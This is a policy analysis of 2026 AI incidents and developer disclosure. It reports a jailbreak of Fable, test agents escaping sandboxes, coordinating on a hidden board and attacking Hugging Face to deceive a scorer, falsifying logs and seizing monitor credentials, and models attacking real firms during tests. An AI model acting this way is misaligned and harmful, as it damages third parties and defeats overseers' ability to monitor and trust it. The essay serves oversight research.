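| 12 June, about 10 p.m. | Anthropic has switched both models off for everyone. |
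| 26 June | The department lets selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again. |
| 30 June | The department lifts the controls. |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide. |

The two sides disagree about the morning of 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source familiar with Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that the government had given no sign before the ultimatum that it regarded Fable as a national security threat.

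The letter mentioned only foreign nationals, but the government meant to remove the models altogether. According to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, realised that the letter would force the models offline and called Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that night. Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

### What evidence did the government have?

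The immediate reason for the order seems to have been Amazon's report. The letter gave no specific reason, and that evening Anthropic wrote that officials had described their evidence only verbally.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) later described the report, in which Amazon's researchers used a prompting technique that got Fable to identify a number of software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic had earlier said the technique was little more than asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the researchers had asked what ordinary defenders would ask, and that the government's response seemed well out of line with what they found.

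Anthropic accepted that the technique worked but disputed that it was dangerous, arguing that the jailbreak gave attackers almost nothing they didn't already have. When Anthropic gave the same problems to less capable models, many, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could also write the same exploit demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models.

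Classifiers make mistakes, so Anthropic tuned Fable's to block many requests that were probably harmless in order to let fewer harmful ones through. A jailbreak can therefore succeed without unlocking anything dangerous, because it may only get answers to those probably harmless requests. Anthropic puts Amazon's technique in this category. The company distinguishes these minor jailbreaks from narrow harmful ones, which unlock a specific dangerous behaviour, and universal ones, which unlock a whole class of such behaviours.

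The company was judging its own product while that product was off the market. But anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the comparison on publicly available models, so the comparison is easier to check than most developers' claims about their systems.

It is uncertain whether the government checked Amazon's finding before acting. A US official told Axios that the government ran its own tests once it became clear that officials had to deal with the issue. Axios' account does not establish whether the tests came before or after the letter, or what they found. Only about a day passed between Jassy's call and the order, so any test in that time must have been quick.

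The government had first-hand evidence of the underlying capability. On 11 June Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, said the head of the NSA had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours. An official later told a journalist at *The Economist* that Warner had misunderstood, and that the work was part of a red-team exercise, an authorised attempt to break into one's own networks to find weaknesses. *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (Defense One, 2026) reports both accounts. Either way, the NSA had seen for itself that Mythos was a powerful hacking tool. But this does not show that a member of the public could get the same help from Fable, which was the question on 12 June.

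Officials were also worried about who had Mythos. After the administration approved the list of 111 organisations, Anthropic told it that about 50 more had received access, according to a *Washington Post* report that Herrera and Nolan summarise. One was a South Korean telecoms company that the administration suspected of ties to China. Other news accounts named a company, which denied any such ties, and a source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic quickly cut off a global telecoms company when the government asked. The *Post* also reported that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. If the report is right, some officials reached their finding before Amazon's researchers reached theirs, partly from information that Anthropic itself supplied.

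The final judgement was political. Lutnick made the decision on 12 June at President Trump's direction, according to Axios. In published accounts of the dispute, CAISI appears mainly after the order, when officials had to decide whether Anthropic's repairs were good enough.

### How access returned

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington within two days. A US official told Axios that the company wanted to prove it had already solved the problem, but that CAISI and the NSA judged its changes inadequate and more repairs followed. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that by 27 June some agencies had concluded that Fable could safely return, but the Pentagon and the NSA had not yet agreed.

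In his letter of 26 June, Lutnick credited Anthropic with significant progress and allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5, as Wingrove and Metz report in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (2026). Fable stayed barred for four more days. Anthropic trained a new classifier that Anthropic says blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. As a result, Fable now refuses more harmless requests during routine programming.

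Anthropic also promised the government more access. For models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, it will give officials early access to the model and its safeguards so that they can run their own tests before a broad release. It will also notify them of significant jailbreaks and provide staff and computing power for joint research. Anthropic presents some of this as a continuation of earlier work, and neither side has described the promises as formal conditions of the models' return. Still, they suggest that the dispute gave the government a better chance of seeing the evidence before the public has the next model.

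The company also began work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for jailbreaks. The proposal scores each technique on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could discover it. On 12 June, officials knew that someone had got past a safeguard, but they had no agreed scale for judging whether the bypass needed only a routine repair or was an emergency.

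According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the safeguards from before and after the repair and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. That is awkward for the government's case, although Anthropic reported it in a post announcing the end of the dispute. But it is compatible with what the official told Axios, because safeguards can be strong overall and still have a flaw that the tester wants fixed.

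### Was the June order justified?

The administration first defends its decision by citing the source of the warning, reportedly Amazon, which Sacks called a highly credible partner that both Anthropic and the government trusted. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, so it stood to lose money if the warning damaged the company. Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) presents Sacks's account alongside Anthropic's. According to Sacks, the jailbreak made a "cyber weapon" usable, the government asked Anthropic to repair Fable or withdraw it, and Anthropic refused. He says the government then imposed export controls reluctantly, as a last resort. A source close to Anthropic told Axios that the company did not refuse to resolve the issue (*They screwed us*, 2026).

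A stronger defence holds even if the jailbreak itself wasn't serious. Anthropic had said publicly that models of this class were too dangerous for general release, and Fable's safeguards were meant to keep the dangerous capabilities from the public. Amazon found a gap in them within days of the launch. Officials could reasonably fear that hostile hackers would find wider gaps, and they could not wait for proof, because a recall can't undo an attack that has already happened. On this view, it doesn't matter that Haiku could repeat Amazon's demonstration, because the demonstration was a sign that the safeguards might fail, and the harm would come from the capabilities they were blocking.

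This defence would also explain why the government singled out one company. An administration official told Axios that other models did not pass the bar that Mythos had set. In the spring, Sacks had put GPT-5.5 on a similar level to Mythos, which counts against this claim, although he was speaking of the earlier Mythos Preview. Later in June, after a request from the administration, OpenAI limited the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners that the government had approved. That is some evidence that officials were worried about the capability and not only about Anthropic.

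Critics reply that the government applied no standard. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepts that a state should be able to block a truly dangerous model, but objects that this decision was made without a formal test or an agreed threshold. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* says the department could have ended speculation about its motives by publishing guidance on the threat and how to remove it. The timing is also hard to defend, because ten days before the order the president had signed an executive order that set up voluntary testing and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Administration officials later complained that Anthropic had failed to honour the executive order, while the company maintained that the government had explicitly approved Fable's release.

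The order's legal basis also fit its purpose poorly. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence uses by people from a defined set of countries, yet it covered every foreign national. Someone who types a question to Fable never receives the model's weights or source code, so the essay questions whether such use counts as an export. Rozenshtein thinks the legal authority is at least plausible. A legal defect would not mean the danger was imaginary, but the poor fit does show that Congress had given the government no tool designed for this purpose. Officials instead used one that did not require them to publish their evidence.

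The charge that the order was politically motivated rests mostly on what officials said. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, whose department had blacklisted Anthropic, celebrated the order. "They screwed us", an administration official told Axios, and a source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that a change of attitude by the company might be the answer if perfect safeguards proved impossible. A White House official denied that the order was connected to the Pentagon dispute and said the administration had never wanted to act. Hyperdimensional, whose author says he is inclined to sympathise with the administration, argues that busy politicians with little technical context brought political prejudice to a technical question.

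The reported plan to impose controls before Fable's release may mean that the jailbreak was a pretext, or equally that the NSA had a settled security concern, based on its own use of Mythos and the growing list of users, and Amazon's report made it more urgent. The source also calls for some caution. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* points out that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman, owns the *Washington Post*, whose story makes Amazon's tip look less decisive.

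The public evidence suggests that the concern about Mythos-class hacking was probably genuine, since the NSA had used the model and AISI had independently found it exceptional. But the particular jailbreak looks too minor to justify withdrawing a product from hundreds of millions of people, and the later talks led to an improved classifier without revealing a graver flaw. Hostility towards Anthropic plausibly affected how much evidence officials thought they needed. Unpublished test results could change this assessment in either direction.

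The events of June show that a developer's judgement need not be final. Anthropic heard about the jailbreak before the government did and decided that it was no emergency. The government overruled the company a day after hearing from Jassy. It used export law and did not declare an emergency, which contradicts the argument's premise that a developer alone chooses what to do until a formal declaration. Developers also have less control over the evidence than the argument implies once a model is public, because outsiders can then test it and tell anyone they like.

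But this route was fragile. The evidence reached the Treasury because an Amazon executive happened to raise it on a call about something else. Amazon also had closer ties to Anthropic than an ordinary outsider would, as an investor and a Glasswing partner. Most importantly, Amazon could test Fable only because Anthropic had released it. If Anthropic had kept the model for its own research, Amazon's researchers and the five other companies would have had nothing to report.

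The order weakened the government's own means of checking, because a state that relies on a developer for access to a model can lose that access when it acts against the developer. The NSA's red teams had used Mythos through Project Glasswing, and they lost access along with everyone else, according to the official whose remarks Defense One reported. Other sources told Defense One that the agency might still have been able to use earlier versions. As written, the ban on foreign nationals would also have covered AISI's staff in London unless they obtained a licence.

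### August: OpenAI restricts Astra

OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August, after only a few days of testing, that it could not rule out "Critical" hacking ability in Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Critical is a capability threshold in the company's Preparedness Framework, a policy dating from December 2023. Earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, had reached only High, the level below.

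A model meets the Critical threshold if it can do either of two things. The first is to find zero-days of all levels of severity in many well-defended real-world systems, and build working exploits for them, without human help. The second is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from start to finish, given only a general goal. Both tests concern what the model can do without a skilled person guiding it, because most would-be attackers don't have one.

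OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) announced on 1 September that Astra had met this definition. In August the company had found only that it could not rule the ability out, but it tightened its controls on that basis, 25 days before it reached a firm conclusion. A policy of waiting for certainty would have left the model under looser controls during that time.

OpenAI paused internal activities involving Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. It isolated test environments, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and strengthened the protection of its weights. It also extended monitoring to every use of Astra with tools. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company wants an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying behaviour. For the most serious alerts, staff are to halt the activity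 if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power that the monitored work needs. OpenAI accepted both this and the pause in its work, which suggests that it took its own finding seriously.

OpenAI also halted some reinforcement learning for two weeks that summer. This pause followed a security incident involving its models and the AI platform Hugging Face, not the finding about Astra. OpenAI then held back its largest planned training run for longer while it raised its security requirements, citing both the incident and the evidence about Astra.

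OpenAI published much more detailed evidence in September. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can write exploits for known flaws. A perfect score can mislead because a model may have seen the answers in its training data, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. All were in V8, the engine that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did far better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol and used two zero-days. Experts also had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. Its browser attack took effect when the browser opened a file, escaped the protective sandbox and ran commands on the computer. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user's account full control.

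OpenAI ran these tests on a model that the public did not have, so no outside company could find the problem the way Amazon had with Fable. In its August announcement, OpenAI described testing by government agencies only as something it would arrange. None of its three posts gives the date it first informed officials, so they may have heard before the public did, but at that stage they could have heard only OpenAI's account of its own tests.

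OpenAI ran the tests, chose the response and decided when the danger was under control. On 28 August it restarted the large training run after putting its new security requirements in place. Four days later it told the public about the restart, its definite finding that Astra was Critical, and its conclusion that the safeguards were good enough for release. The system card announcing the release describes Astra as OpenAI's first model at the Critical level.

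The August case supports the argument more strongly than the April one because the government had by then shown its power over developers. In June an administration official had told Axios that any model at or above Mythos's level would have to go through the administration, and the government had just kept two such models offline for weeks. OpenAI knew this, which gave it a reason to be careful and perhaps to speak early. But the government's power did not provide officials with the test results, and without those they had no particular reason to stop work on Astra.

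The April and August cases may still make developers look more forthcoming than they are. Both are known because a company chose to announce an alarming finding about its own model. If another developer had reached a similar finding about an internal model and kept quiet, there would be no third case to study. The two disclosures therefore show that developers can make a finding before governments do, but not how often developers share one.

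## Do developers know when something has gone wrong?

In the April and August cases, a company tested a model, understood the result and acted on it. In July, however, OpenAI's records showed its models breaking into another company's systems, but nobody at OpenAI realised this until a week after the break-in ended.

The other company was Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well several models could hack. Each of its 898 tasks identifies a software flaw, which the model must exploit to retrieve a piece of secret data, the flag, as proof. The models ran as agents, using software tools for long periods without a person directing each step. OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally block hacking and relied instead on sandboxes, isolated computing environments that should have kept each agent away from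 the internet and other agents.

Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a research model that only a few OpenAI staff used. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

### What OpenAI's staff saw

Most of the dates come from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August and from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).

| Date | Event | Who knew what |
|---|---|---|
| May | During training, agents leave notes for one another in a shared software store, which becomes a message board. Some reach the internet. | Late in the month, an internal OpenAI team sees examples of both. |
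| 27 June | A security tool flags suspicious activity on OpenAI's research network. | Responders trace it to ExploitGym and the message board. On-call staff advise that the test need not stop. |
| 5 July | Responders find that an intruder has administrator control of the software store. | The leaders handling the incident don't know about the message board. |
| 7 to 8 July | OpenAI restarts its hacking tests. Agents soon get back onto the internet and build a new board. | OpenAI doesn't notice. |
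| 11 to 13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. | Hugging Face detects the attack and shuts it out. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the breach and says it has told law enforcement. | It knows that an AI system did it, but not which one. |
| 17 July | OpenAI asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the breach affected OpenAI's data. | OpenAI sees itself as a possible victim. |
| 19 July | A security tool flags an attack on OpenAI's own systems. | OpenAI sees no link to Hugging Face. |
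| 20 July | The two companies compare stolen credentials. | Both learn that they are investigating the same incident. |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its models' role. | The public knows. |

Before the attack, three groups at OpenAI each understood part of the problem. In May, one team saw agents communicating and going online when they shouldn't. In June, responders worked out that agents were using the message board to move through the network, but thought the test could safely continue. In July, leaders took a compromised server offline, cancelled the agents' credentials and blocked the route they had used. Rebuilding the server also wiped the message board as a side effect, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). A Fortune article of 6 August 2026, on a talk by OpenAI staff at the Black Hat security conference, gave a more flattering version, in which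 the company discovered the messages in early July and shut the operation down.

OpenAI says the agents' behaviour did not fit its usual categories of safety incident and security incident, so no single team was responsible for dealing with all of it. In its technical report, the company concedes that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response. In its harsher summary, published the same day, it says they "should have".

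Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these episodes as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. They look clearer in hindsight than they were at the time, since agents often take odd shortcuts in training and most of those shortcuts do no harm outside it. But by 5 July OpenAI knew that something had taken over part of its research infrastructure, and two days later the company restarted the hacking tests.

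OpenAI also had a tool that would probably have caught the attack. It uses AI monitors to read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, and flag worrying plans. Before July the monitors covered many training runs and most internal coding, but they did not run on these tests. OpenAI later found that the tool's current version would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

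### What alerted OpenAI?

OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first statement, on 21 July, that its security team had discovered the activity internally. A few days later, Reuters cited two people familiar with the matter who said OpenAI realised its agent was responsible only after Hugging Face's announcement (reproduced in CTech's *OpenAI took days to realize its own AI agent breached Hugging Face*). Staff spotted clues in internal logs over the weekend of 18 and 19 July, but Reuters could not establish what had made them look. An OpenAI spokeswoman said the report contained several inaccuracies but declined to specify them.

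Hugging Face had reported the attack to the FBI before OpenAI got in touch. Paganini (2026), summarising the Reuters report for the website Security Affairs, wrote that OpenAI discovered the breach "only after FBI involvement", which could suggest that the bureau uncovered it. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) more carefully stated that OpenAI discovered the breach after somebody had notified the FBI. Neither account reports that the FBI told OpenAI anything, and the bureau declined to comment to Reuters.

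OpenAI's technical report includes details that Reuters left out. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual use of credentials, and investigators linked it to ExploitGym. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had saved, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already cancelled two of them while responding to its own breach. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, gives the same sequence from the Black Hat talk and says OpenAI realised what had happened during its exchange with Hugging Face.

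The accounts are mostly compatible. As OpenAI said, its monitoring started the investigation, but the monitoring had detected a later attack on OpenAI itself. The attack on Hugging Face had ended six days earlier. Nobody had connected any alarm to it, and OpenAI needed Hugging Face's evidence to make the connection. The announcement of 16 July may also have made staff more watchful that weekend, but no published evidence shows whether it did.

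If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have taken much longer to find out. Hugging Face might then have traced the attack to OpenAI on its own, because its investigators had found the name of an OpenAI server. It's unclear from OpenAI's report whether the investigators had recognised the name before the two companies spoke.

Law enforcement therefore knew about the attack at least four days before OpenAI knew that it was the source. But Hugging Face could not tell the authorities whose model was responsible. It had recorded more than 17,000 events from the attack, and it suspected either a commercial model with its safeguards broken or an open-weight model with none. When its staff tried to analyse the records with leading commercial models, their safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack material, so the staff used an open-weight model instead. Meanwhile,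 OpenAI had records of the cause but didn't know about the damage.

The victim, Hugging Face, also published a detailed report before OpenAI did. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasts Hugging Face's report of late July with the short update OpenAI had given by then. OpenAI published its full report four weeks later.

### Why the agents attacked

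OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, to study how the agents had behaved. Three researchers spent six days at the company. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files on the main board, and about 700 of those agents had joined the attack.

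The trouble started with impossible tasks. ExploitGym estimates that the named flaw can't be exploited in roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the target programs. This was unintentional, since it is often hard to tell whether a flaw is exploitable. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that these made up 93 per cent of the tasks discussed on the board. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, found one another and began to share what they learned.

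Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, but most of them didn't stop. They had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the automatic scorer would also check how an agent had obtained its flag. They spent much of their effort trying to deceive the scorer, and METR and Redwood concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

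This conclusion corrected OpenAI's account. On 21 July the company had written that the models broke into Hugging Face to obtain test solutions. In its summary of 26 August it still named looking up solutions online as a primary driver, although it acknowledged in the same document that most agents already had the right flag. The difference matters because copying an answer is a familiar kind of cheating, whereas these agents were trying to mislead the system that checked their work.

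Some agents also tried to falsify the record of their own actions. METR and Redwood found false entries in about 7 per cent of the transcripts they examined. All were small experiments, and the agents' written reasoning was about fooling the automatic scorer rather than people. The researchers found no sign of extensive falsification but could not rule it out. On 19 July, agents also obtained credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool, less than three hours after the tool raised the alarm. Controlling the logs helps a developer less if the models it is testing can alter them.

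Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, some wrote that it was unethical, and a few refused to take part. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack, more than 90 per cent joined in, usually reasoning that it would help the others.

METR and Redwood have strong evidence of what the agents did and of the reasons the agents wrote down. They first worked from about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected, pointed out the gaps, and later received a much fuller set that led them to revise their report substantially. But there was too much material to read, so they delegated most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. They caught it making errors and sometimes describing the agents too charitably, and they could not rule out that it had misled them deliberately.

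The investigation did not cover how training had produced such agents or how well OpenAI had detected and handled the incident. The only evidence about training comes from OpenAI. The company later reviewed its logs and found that agents had probed their surroundings more and more often during one of the training runs behind the research model. In some cases, training had rewarded them for it. OpenAI had the logs all along but measured the trend only after the attack.

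### Intrusions at Anthropic and Meta

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check whether the same thing had happened in its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives the results. The company began the review on 23 July and stopped all its hacking tests that day, after finding signs that models had reached the internet. By the next day it had identified three intrusions into real organisations. The intrusions involved six of the 141,006 test runs reviewed, the earliest from April.

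The intrusions happened in tests that an outside firm, Irregular, had built for Anthropic. The model's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target, extracted credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of production data. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that 15 real systems installed, including one belonging to a security company. An unreleased research model broke into a third organisation, then stopped when it worked out that its target was real.

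Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had known about the open connection. Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July, and the two it could reach had noticed nothing. So nobody knew about these intrusions for up to three months, although the evidence was in Anthropic's files.

Anthropic's first review also missed a fourth intrusion, from January, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic found it in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR, in a batch that its AI-assisted search had overlooked. Anthropic's later assessment describes a much wider search of about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

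Anthropic also changed its interpretation of the evidence. In July it had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning how well their behaviour matches what their developers intend. It said the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were simulated. Anthropic later decided it should not have relied so heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. It reran Mythos 5 from points within the incident and edited the evidence the model saw. Making it clearer that the target was real did not meaningfully change the model's behaviour, and the model backed down only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets the evidence in whatever way lets it continue.

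Anthropic had also been somewhat reassured by the research model that stopped by itself. But when Anthropic reran that case, the model kept attacking most of the time, so stopping may have been luck.

The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that one partner built all four tests, and treats this as a fault in the supply of evaluations rather than four separate model failures. The shared fault explains how the models got online, but not why Mythos 5 kept attacking as signs increased that the target was real. Anthropic's reruns suggest that fixing the connection would not solve that problem.

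Meta's case became public in early August. Mann's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* reported, citing unnamed sources, that Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into another company and changed its internal systems. According to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026), Meta said it was investigating an incident in which a configuration error by the contractor Irregular had given a Meta model internet access. eSecurity Planet's *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test* reports that Irregular had notified Meta, so the contractor knew before the developer did. Irregular said the model had not escaped a sandbox or done anything sophisticated.

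A government body, AISI, discovered another case. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, AISI reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of AISI's tests. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access. Because AISI was running the test, it had the evidence without having to ask Anthropic.

### Does a developer's ignorance weaken the argument?

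In these cases, Anthropic held evidence without understanding it. For about seven months it had a record of what Opus 4.6 did in January but knew no more about the intrusion than the public did. Mythos 5 had probably attacked real systems by its release on 9 June, because Anthropic normally runs such tests before it releases a model. If so, neither Anthropic nor the US government knew that Anthropic's files already contained much stronger evidence of danger than the fairly minor jailbreak of Mythos 5's sister model they were arguing over.

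Developers are not always the first to know when something has gone wrong. Hugging Face recognised an AI-driven attack before OpenAI knew there had been one, Irregular knew about Meta's incident before Meta, and METR and Redwood corrected OpenAI's explanation of the attack. These cases weaken the argument that developers decide first, which partly assumes that a developer's staff can usually interpret the evidence sooner and better than officials can. A company can hardly decide whether a danger amounts to an emergency before it has noticed the danger. Speaking of "the developer" as if it were one person is also misleading. Before the attack, the people at OpenAI who came closest to deciding whether there was an emergency were on-call staff, who advised on 27 June that the test could go on, while leaders who might have judged differently lacked the facts.

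For a government, however, a developer that doesn't know about a problem is no better than one that keeps quiet about it. If an official had called OpenAI on 17 July to ask whether its models had attacked Hugging Face, the company could honestly have said that it had no reason to think so. An official can treat a secretive company with suspicion, but will find it harder to discount sincere reassurance from a company that hasn't looked. What Hugging Face and law enforcement knew didn't make up for OpenAI's ignorance, because neither could order a halt to tests that they didn't know were running.

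So the cases weaken the claim that developers know first, but they show that the underlying problem is worse. Developers reliably have the first opportunity to know, but whether they use it depends on which tests they monitor, how they train their responders and whether a warning reaches someone with the authority to stop the work. Those choices come before any decision about disclosure. A rule requiring OpenAI to report everything its leaders knew would have produced no report about Hugging Face until 20 July, a week after the attack ended.

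Giving officials the raw records would not have been enough either, because they would have needed AI systems to read the same hundreds of millions of transcripts. Those systems make mistakes, as Anthropic's first search did. Anthropic also found that one of its newer monitors, which reviews transcripts afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 intrusion because the model's written reasoning would have led it to classify the target as simulated.

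The search was not especially hard, though, once someone had a reason to do it. Anthropic took two days to find three intrusions, the earliest of which had gone unnoticed since April. It looked because OpenAI had published its own failure, and it found a fourth intrusion because METR was going to examine the transcripts. Public disclosure by one company can therefore help another find incidents it has missed, which a purely confidential report to a government might not do.

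The known cases probably include the easiest ones to detect. In one, hundreds of agents attacked a company with good security staff and left thousands of traces. But the organisations that Anthropic's models entered noticed nothing, and a model that misbehaved only inside its developer's network would leave no outside victim to complain. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. A researcher who investigated the attack warns in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that it might be the last major warning shot.

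Searching for problems takes staff time and computing power, and it can also force a company to make unwelcome disclosures. Anthropic's search obliged it to tell several organisations that its models had broken into their systems, and then to admit that its first count was wrong. A company that wants to avoid such disclosures has a reason not to search.

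## Would a developer tell a government what it knows?

A developer that finds something alarming in its records still has to decide whether to tell a government. Economists have studied decisions like this since about 1980, usually by modeling a seller who knows more about a product than its buyers do. Their earliest result was optimistic, implying that a government could learn almost everything without forcing anyone to disclose it.

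### Why silence might not pay

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) describes a seller with a box of apples. Buyers know that the box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller may be vague but may not lie. If the seller labels the box "at least six apples", buyers conclude that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. If there is no label, they conclude that the box is empty. Buyers assume the smallest number consistent with the label, so the seller does best by stating the exact number.

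Economists call this process unravelling. Smith's *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8* illustrates it with students whose grades are spread evenly between 2.0 and 4.0. Suppose only those above 3.8 reveal their grades. An employer will then assume that a silent student has 2.9, the average of the rest, so everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 gains by revealing their grade. Once they do, the average for silent students falls to 2.45, and more of them reveal theirs. This continues until only the student with the lowest grade has no reason to reveal it.

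The same should happen with AI developers if each wants its model to look safe. Developers with reassuring test results publish them, officials grow suspicious of the others, and in the end only the developer with the worst results stays silent, so its silence reveals how bad they are. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, gave a regulated firm trying to influence its regulator as one example of what he called a persuasion game. He found that the interested party reveals everything if communication costs nothing and the decision-maker can tell whenever information is withheld.

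The condition about detection is hard to meet. In Grossman's example, buyers know that the seller has counted the apples, but officials often can't tell whether a developer has looked for a danger, let alone found one. In mid-July OpenAI said nothing about its models' attack on Hugging Face because the company didn't yet know about the attack.

### When silence could mean ignorance

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why company managers withhold information even when releasing it wouldn't affect the company's future earnings. One explanation is that investors aren't sure whether the managers have any information, so a manager with bad news can appear to have no news by staying silent.

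To see how much a developer could hide in this way, suppose that a model's safety is a number from 0 (most dangerous) to 1 (safest), with every value equally likely. With probability q, the developer has evidence that reveals the number. The developer can show this evidence or stay silent, but it can't fake evidence or prove that it has none. It wants the government's estimate of the model's safety to be as high as possible. If the developer stays silent, the government assumes that the model's safety is t, the average for all models whose developers would stay silent.

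A developer with evidence will show it if the model's safety is above t and hide it if the safety is below t. So t is also the cut-off for silence. Two groups of developers say nothing:

- Developers without evidence make up a share 1 − q of all developers, and their models have an average safety of ½.
- Developers with evidence below the cut-off make up a share qt, and their models have an average safety of t/2.

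The average across both groups must equal t:

t = [(1 − q) × ½ + qt × t/2] / [(1 − q) + qt]

Multiplying both sides by the denominator, doubling and collecting terms gives a quadratic equation:

qt² + 2(1 − q)t − (1 − q) = 0

In the quadratic formula, the expression under the root simplifies to 1 − q, and the positive solution is:

t = (√(1 − q) − (1 − q)) / q

| Chance that a developer has evidence (q) | Cut-off for silence (t) | Share of all developers who stay silent | Share of silent developers who are hiding evidence |
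|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.41 | 71% | 29% |
| 90% | 0.24 | 32% | 68% |
| 99% | 0.09 | 10% | 90% |

If officials think there is a 50 per cent chance that a developer has evidence (q = 0.5), a developer whose tests put its model at 0.05 can stay silent, and the government will treat the model as a 0.41. Silence becomes more suspicious as officials grow more confident that developers have evidence, but the score below which developers stay silent falls slowly. Officials would have to be about 99.99 per cent sure that the developer had evidence to bring that cut-off down to 0.01. The models that matter in an emergency are the most dangerous ones, and these are the last to come to light because they have the lowest scores.

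The value of q depends on what officials are asking about. They can be almost certain that a leading developer has tested its newest public model for hacking ability, so silence about the results would look bad. They can be much less certain about an internal model they have never heard of, or about a kind of failure that nobody may have looked for.

### What the model assumes

The example assumes that disclosure has no downside for the developer. If it has one, some developers stay silent even when officials know they have evidence. Suppose q is 1 and disclosing is as bad for a developer as a fall of c in its perceived safety. A developer at the cut-off T does equally well by speaking, which yields T − c, and by staying silent, which yields T/2, the average of everyone below it. So T = 2c, and if c is 0.1, every developer whose model is below 0.2 stays silent. *Information Divergence and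 Endogenous Evolution of Asymmetric Information*, a 2026 paper, applies similar reasoning to the age of evidence. If certifying evidence costs anything, companies with fresh evidence certify it and those with sufficiently stale evidence don't. Staleness matters for internal AI models because engineers can change them at any time.

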